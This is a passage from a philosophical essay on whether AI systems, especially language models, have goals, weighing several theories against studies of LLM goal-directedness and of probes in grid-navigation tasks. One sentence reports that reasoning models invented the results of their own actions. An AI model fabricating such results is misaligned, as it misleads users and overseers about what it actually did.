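| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5.4 | Left |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.5 | 5.4 | Left |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 5.4 | Right |

On the first visit, eating the sugar earns no reward, and the value of eating it falls from 10 to 5. The value of going left falls only on the second visit, when it moves halfway from 9 towards 4.5 (0.9 × 5). The mouse makes three useless trips left before it goes right.

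In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls the planner's method goal-directed control and the learner's method habitual control, terms that psychologists also apply to rats. The learner resembles the rats that had earned 500 pellets and kept pressing the lever for food they disliked. Dung allows that the learner has preferences in a minimal sense, but thinks only the planner responds directly to the value of outcomes.

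A quick change of behaviour does not prove that a system is a planner, however. If a red light came on whenever sugar was worthless, and the learner had trained with the light both on and off, it would have stored a separate value for going left in each condition. Its mouse would then turn right as soon as the light came on. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to devalue the sugar in a way the system had never encountered. This is difficult with a language model, which was trained on many descriptions of people who stop wanting things.

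### Goals that come from training

Butlin thinks that systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals and are agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must *learn* to act on inner states that carry information about its surroundings. For example, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets has a visual state that correlates with them, and this state comes to cause pecking because of that correlation.

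Butlin objects that the theory also counts AlexNet as an agent. AlexNet is a program from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in it is correlated with pictures of pandas, and the program learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. Yet it seems to have only a function, which is to classify pictures.

According to Butlin, the difference lies in how the systems learn. AlexNet's trainers supply the correct label for each picture, and AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner receives a reward but no correct answer, and its actions change the situations it then faces. It can therefore learn to do something that brings no reward now but leads to one later. Turning left at the fork brings no immediate reward, but the learner gives it a value of 9 because it leads to the sugar.

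This distinction explains fairly well why a program that plays video games seems more like an agent than one that labels photographs. But it makes having a goal depend on a system's past. Suppose that a programmer who knew nothing about the learner happened to type the same numbers into another machine. The two machines would behave identically, and the same inner states would produce their behaviour, but Butlin's view seems to imply that only the learner had a goal. Woodfield would have to treat them alike. A traditional chess program also has no goal on Butlin's view, even when it sacrifices its queen to force checkmate. Butlin grants that the requirement of learning needs more defence than he gives it.

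The history of training may also leave open *which* goal a system has. Francis Rhys Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that what designers reward may not become the system's goal. If the sugar always came in a blue dish, the mouse's history fits the goal of reaching sugar and that of reaching blue dishes equally well. An experimenter could put the sugar in a white dish and see whether the mouse approached it or an empty blue one, but the result would depend on what the training had produced in the mouse.

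Language models are a mixed case. When a model learns to predict text, its guesses don't affect which passage comes next, so this stage resembles AlexNet's training and would give the model only a function. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, which Francis Ward thinks can help models with tools to pursue goals over longer periods. By Butlin's standard, the best candidates for having goals are models rewarded at the end of a long task, such as getting a program to work. Dung, by contrast, thinks that we can best predict large language models by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately, and that this is enough for them to have a minimal goal.

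### Whether a system's goals cohere

A house might contain a heater that keeps the temperature above 22 degrees and a cooler that keeps it below 18. Each device does its job, but together they only waste electricity, and it would be odd to call the house an agent with two goals. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues that an agent's goals must cohere to some extent. In *Representation and Agency*, where he summarises the paper, Shea contrasts instrumentalist accounts, on which representing a goal means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, with accounts that require real inner representations. He thinks that Dennett's intentional stance already requires coherence, because it treats a system as a single rational agent. Accounts based on inner representations usually omit this requirement.

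Woodfield's model also leaves out coherence, since it applies to one piece of behaviour at a time. It could hardly require perfect coherence, because people often want things they can't have together, as Ana did with her visit and her concert. But Ana could still choose one, and Shea says a system becomes more of an agent as its mechanisms for achieving unity of purpose become more sophisticated. On this view, coherence is a requirement for being an agent, but not obviously for having a goal.

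The simpler systems meet this criterion easily. The chess program has only one overall goal, and the learner and the planner put every reward on the same numerical scale, so they choose between sugar and grain by comparing two numbers.

A language model can write as a doctor who wants to save a patient and then as a poisoner who wants to kill him. If both are goals of the model, it is a weaker candidate for agency than the house. One could reply that the model's single goal is to play whichever character the text requires, as an actor may play Othello one night and Iago the next. But an actor also has goals offstage, such as earning a living, which explain why he takes both parts. The only such goal the model might have is predicting text, and by Butlin's standard that may be merely its function.

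Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless in every conversation, which pushes them towards a single character. But Francis Ward notes that language models may respond to irrelevant features of a prompt. He would attribute agency more readily to a system that pursued coherent goals across many environments.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the system. A buyer and a seller may each ask the same model to negotiate for them, and it will then work for a low price in one conversation and a high price in the other. The model as a whole has no unity of purpose here, but each conversation might, so a language model could meet Shea's requirement during a single task and fail it over a day. We could think of each conversation as a separate agent that shares its abilities with the others.

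### How the five systems compare

| | Same outcome by different routes | Attributing a goal helps prediction | Goal from training | Adjusts at once to a lost reward | Inner state about the outcome | Coherent goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess program** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| **Stored-value learner** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| **Planner** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
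| **Language model** | Partly | Yes | Only from later training | Usually, if told | Unclear | Doubtful |
| **Language model with tools** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rewarded for whole tasks | Usually, if told | Unclear | Within one task |

An externalist would count most of these systems as goal-directed. The chess program can force checkmate against many defences, and the learner and the planner can reach the food from different parts of the maze, as long as the maze resembles those they trained in. A language model answering a single question has little chance to recover from a setback, but in a longer conversation it can try another explanation if the first one fails. With tools, it can look for a second web page when the first won't load.

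Attributing a goal helps to predict all five. Dung thinks it does not help with a pocket calculator, because saying that the calculator aims to calculate correctly adds nothing to our understanding. But attributing a goal to the chess program clearly helps its opponents.

The chess program responds at once to a change in value because it calculates each move afresh. If a programmer lowers the queen's value from nine pawns to one, the program may give up the queen on the next move. Similarly, a model that is recommending restaurants will usually stop if the user says that dinner is cancelled. We can't tell from this whether the model used something like a stored value for dinner or has learned how such conversations go.

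The stricter reading of Woodfield's broader concept requires an inner state about the outcome. The planner's record that sugar is worth 10 fits this well if its link with actual or simulated sugar makes it about sugar. The chess program's test for checkmate guides its search, but a critic could say that the test is about checkmate only to the programmers. The learner's number for "left" does not refer to sugar, although a large network that stores such values might represent more than the values. Whether we can say that language models have such a state depends on what researchers find inside them.

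Dung doesn't think that we have to choose a single criterion. He rates systems on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness**, which all living things and some machines have to a minimal degree.
- **Autonomy**, which ChatGPT lacks because it does nothing until someone gives it a prompt.
- **Efficacy**, or affecting the world without help. A language model without tools lacks it.
- **Planning**, which requires learning that one outcome is useful for reaching another.
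- **Acting for reasons**, which in his view probably requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

If agency has several dimensions, one system may be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. This is useful for comparing machines, but some dimensions, such as efficacy, concern what a system can do about its goals rather than the goals themselves. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very low efficacy. That person's goals may not have changed. Similarly, connecting a language model to a web browser increases its efficacy without changing anything inside the model.

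Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?*, comes closest to applying Woodfield's core concept to machines. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of possible states. On these definitions, he thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. The definitions alone would probably count a thermostat as an agent, so whether a system qualifies depends largely on whether we would miss something by describing only its low-level workings. For free will, List also requires *causal control*, meaning that a system's beliefs and desires make a difference to what it does. On Woodfield's model, this is already part of having a goal.

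### The designer's goals and the system's own

Critics object that a machine's goals belong to the people who built it. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of a program that monitors people's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, the program may overestimate the risk that someone will harm themselves, and advise them accordingly. It learns for itself which messages are warning signs, but its designers chose the goal of getting people to seek help. Popa argues that any goals such a system sets itself are sub-goals of human goals like this one, whereas an animal has goals, such as survival and reproduction, that no designer gave it. Even if engineers made artificial creatures that reproduced, the aims of the research project would explain why the creatures reproduced.

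Popa's argument is persuasive about responsibility, her main concern. If the program fails, it makes sense to look at the people who designed it and approved its use. But a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. A shop assistant who wants to sell umbrellas only because her employer told her to is still trying to sell them. Woodfield asks what produces the behaviour now, and a sub-goal would be enough to meet his criterion.

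Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are agents. They think agents pursue their own objectives while continuously interacting with their surroundings, as a bacterium does when it adjusts to stay alive. In their view, current AI systems work within "pre-programmed objectives", so their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real".

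The comparison with bacteria weakens this argument. A bacterium did not choose its goal of finding food and can't reconsider it. If a goal fixed by evolution can still belong to the bacterium, anyone making the argument must explain why a goal fixed by training can't belong to a machine. "Pre-programmed" also describes the chess program much better than a trained system, which may pursue a goal that nobody intended.

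Formosa and colleagues also complain that language models can't adapt to new experience. The preprint *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* requires, more precisely, that a system's own activity change the rules by which it processes information, which excludes thermostats. The stored-value learner seems to meet this requirement while it is learning and to fail it once an engineer freezes its values, even though its mouse still chooses the same path. This seems too strict a requirement for having goals, since a patient who can no longer form new memories still picks up a glass in order to drink.

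The same paper also discusses a more demanding standard, full autonomy, which involves reflecting critically on one's values. Formosa and colleagues say that AI systems resemble people whose values come from oppressive upbringings. The comparison is apt, but such people still have goals. They lack the kind of independence that Frankfurt and Bratman discussed.

McShea has a different objection. In *Machine wanting* (2013) he argues:

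1. Wants are physical things or events, whereas logic deals with propositions.
2. No chain of pure logic can therefore end in a want.
3. So a machine that used only logic would never want anything, and nothing would motivate its behaviour.

The argument is partly right, because the facts that sugar is on the left and grain is on the right don't imply which way to go. But the planner does not derive the value of sugar from such facts. It stores that value as a number, which is a physical state of the computer, and changing the number changes where the mouse goes. The argument implies that a machine can't acquire its first want by reasoning, which is probably true of people as well.

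To say more about artificial agents, McShea needs his theory that larger fields direct goal-directed things. He allows that a computer could simulate such a field, though he suspects a physical one would work better. His view therefore does not rule out artificial goals, and it faces the same difficulties with missing goals here as it does with animals.

### Whether language models pursue assigned goals

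A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as follows:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

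The achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that does as well as it can scores 1, even if other models do better. For example, if random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and the model is able to build one of 17 centimetres but builds one of 16.5, it scores 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

In one task, a model had three, four or five simulated blocks, each between five and ten centimetres high, and had to build the highest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times. The measurements were typically off by a tenth of the block's height, and the researchers told the model that repeating them would help. They separately had it estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how well it should have done with the tower. In other tasks, the model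 had to divide blocks into two equally high towers, or build towers despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a task that required two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then carried on without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by about a millimetre, but a single reading of such a block could easily be off by a centimetre. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the error.

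Encouragement made only a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and also when the researchers measured their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable.

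It is less clear that Everitt and colleagues' method measures whether a model *has* the goal. A model may work carelessly and still have the goal, just as a student who does his homework carelessly is still trying to finish it. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which would compete with taking careful measurements. Their method also assumes that a model tries harder at the small tasks than at the large ones. They queried the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the results of their own actions. Later systems may therefore do much better.

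Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move one step at a time through a fully visible grid to a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids became larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction.

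When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Picking up unneeded keys looks like a habit that interferes with a goal, as when the baby reached for the toy's old hiding place, but behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is that or a sensible precaution by a system that thought the key might be useful.

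### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. They trained small separate programs, called probes, to work out from these numbers what was in each square. Using activations from before the model began to reason, the best probe correctly identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares. It spread its prediction of the goal over several neighbouring squares, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in a 15 by 15 grid. A simpler probe identified at most 39 per cent of squares in the same comparison.

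Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time when it used activations from after the reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. When it used activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but random guessing is a weak baseline, since a probe that detected only that the goal was below and to the right would also beat it.

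The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of its mistaken moves would have been correct on the map the probe recovered. If this is right, many failures came from something like a false belief, like Peter's mistake in taking an antibiotic for flu. Overall, however, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better (about 87 per cent) than the recovered map (82.5 per cent). The match improved when the researchers accepted several possible positions for the model and the goal, but accepting more positions makes a match easier to find.

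It is also uncertain whether the states the probes read produce the behaviour. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different position. Changing a single layer at the points they had used for the probes had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. Altering every layer at the description comes close to showing the model a different grid. Woodfield's "because" and List's causal control both require more than this evidence, since a state could carry information about the goal without helping to cause the next move.

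Even a causal link would leave the desire half of Woodfield's model untested. The probes found the positions of walls as well as the goal, so finding a position in the network doesn't show that the model wants to reach it. A state that registers where the goal is resembles a belief. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive Representation and the Job Description Challenge*, observes that philosophers have mostly studied representations of what the world is like, and asks when a *directive* state, one that shapes what a system does, counts as a representation. A desire for the goal square would be a directive state. To find one, researchers could try to alter something in the network so that the model heads for the key while its map of the grid stays the same. If the same alteration worked in unfamiliar grids, and made the model take whatever route led to the key, it would be good evidence for an analogue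 of desire.

### Where the analogical extension goes wrong

A ten-line computer program could satisfy a loose reading of Woodfield's broader concept. It could store "sugar: 10", "grain: 6" and "left leads to sugar", and choose accordingly. It would switch to grain as soon as someone changed the 10 to 0, and so pass a test that some rats fail. If internal states only need to play a causal role similar to that of desires and beliefs, this program has a goal.

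Requiring a system's internal states to be about the outcome seems to exclude a program that uses the word "sugar", because the word means something only to the programmer, who could replace it with "x" without changing what the program does. But the requirement doesn't exclude a car's navigation system, which has a state that registers the destination and a map that corresponds to real roads, and which finds a new route when the driver takes a wrong turn. One could argue that its states are about places only because people use them that way, but this is harder to maintain because satellite signals keep its record of the car's position accurate whether or not anyone is looking. It seems better to accept that the navigation system has a very simple goal, but deny that having a goal is enough to make it an agent.

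The broader concept may also exclude too much. If the stored-value learner has no state about sugar, its mouse does not go left in order to get sugar. Woodfield can defend this conclusion, because he would say the same about a rat that presses a lever out of habit. But the rat does other things because it wants something, whereas the learner only follows its stored values. If goals are necessary for agency, the learner is not an agent, even if it plays video games well. Butlin would find this unacceptable, since such systems are his main examples of artificial agents.

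Language models raise a different risk of excluding too much. A desire might be spread across a whole network in a form that current probes can't find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it is absent. Woodfield's analysis requires that a desire help to produce the behaviour, not that it be located in one place, and a researcher might be able to show this by changing many parts of the network together. But if the only change that affects the behaviour is to rewrite the instructions and everything that follows from them, it is hard to distinguish a model that wants what the user asked for from one that has only read the request.
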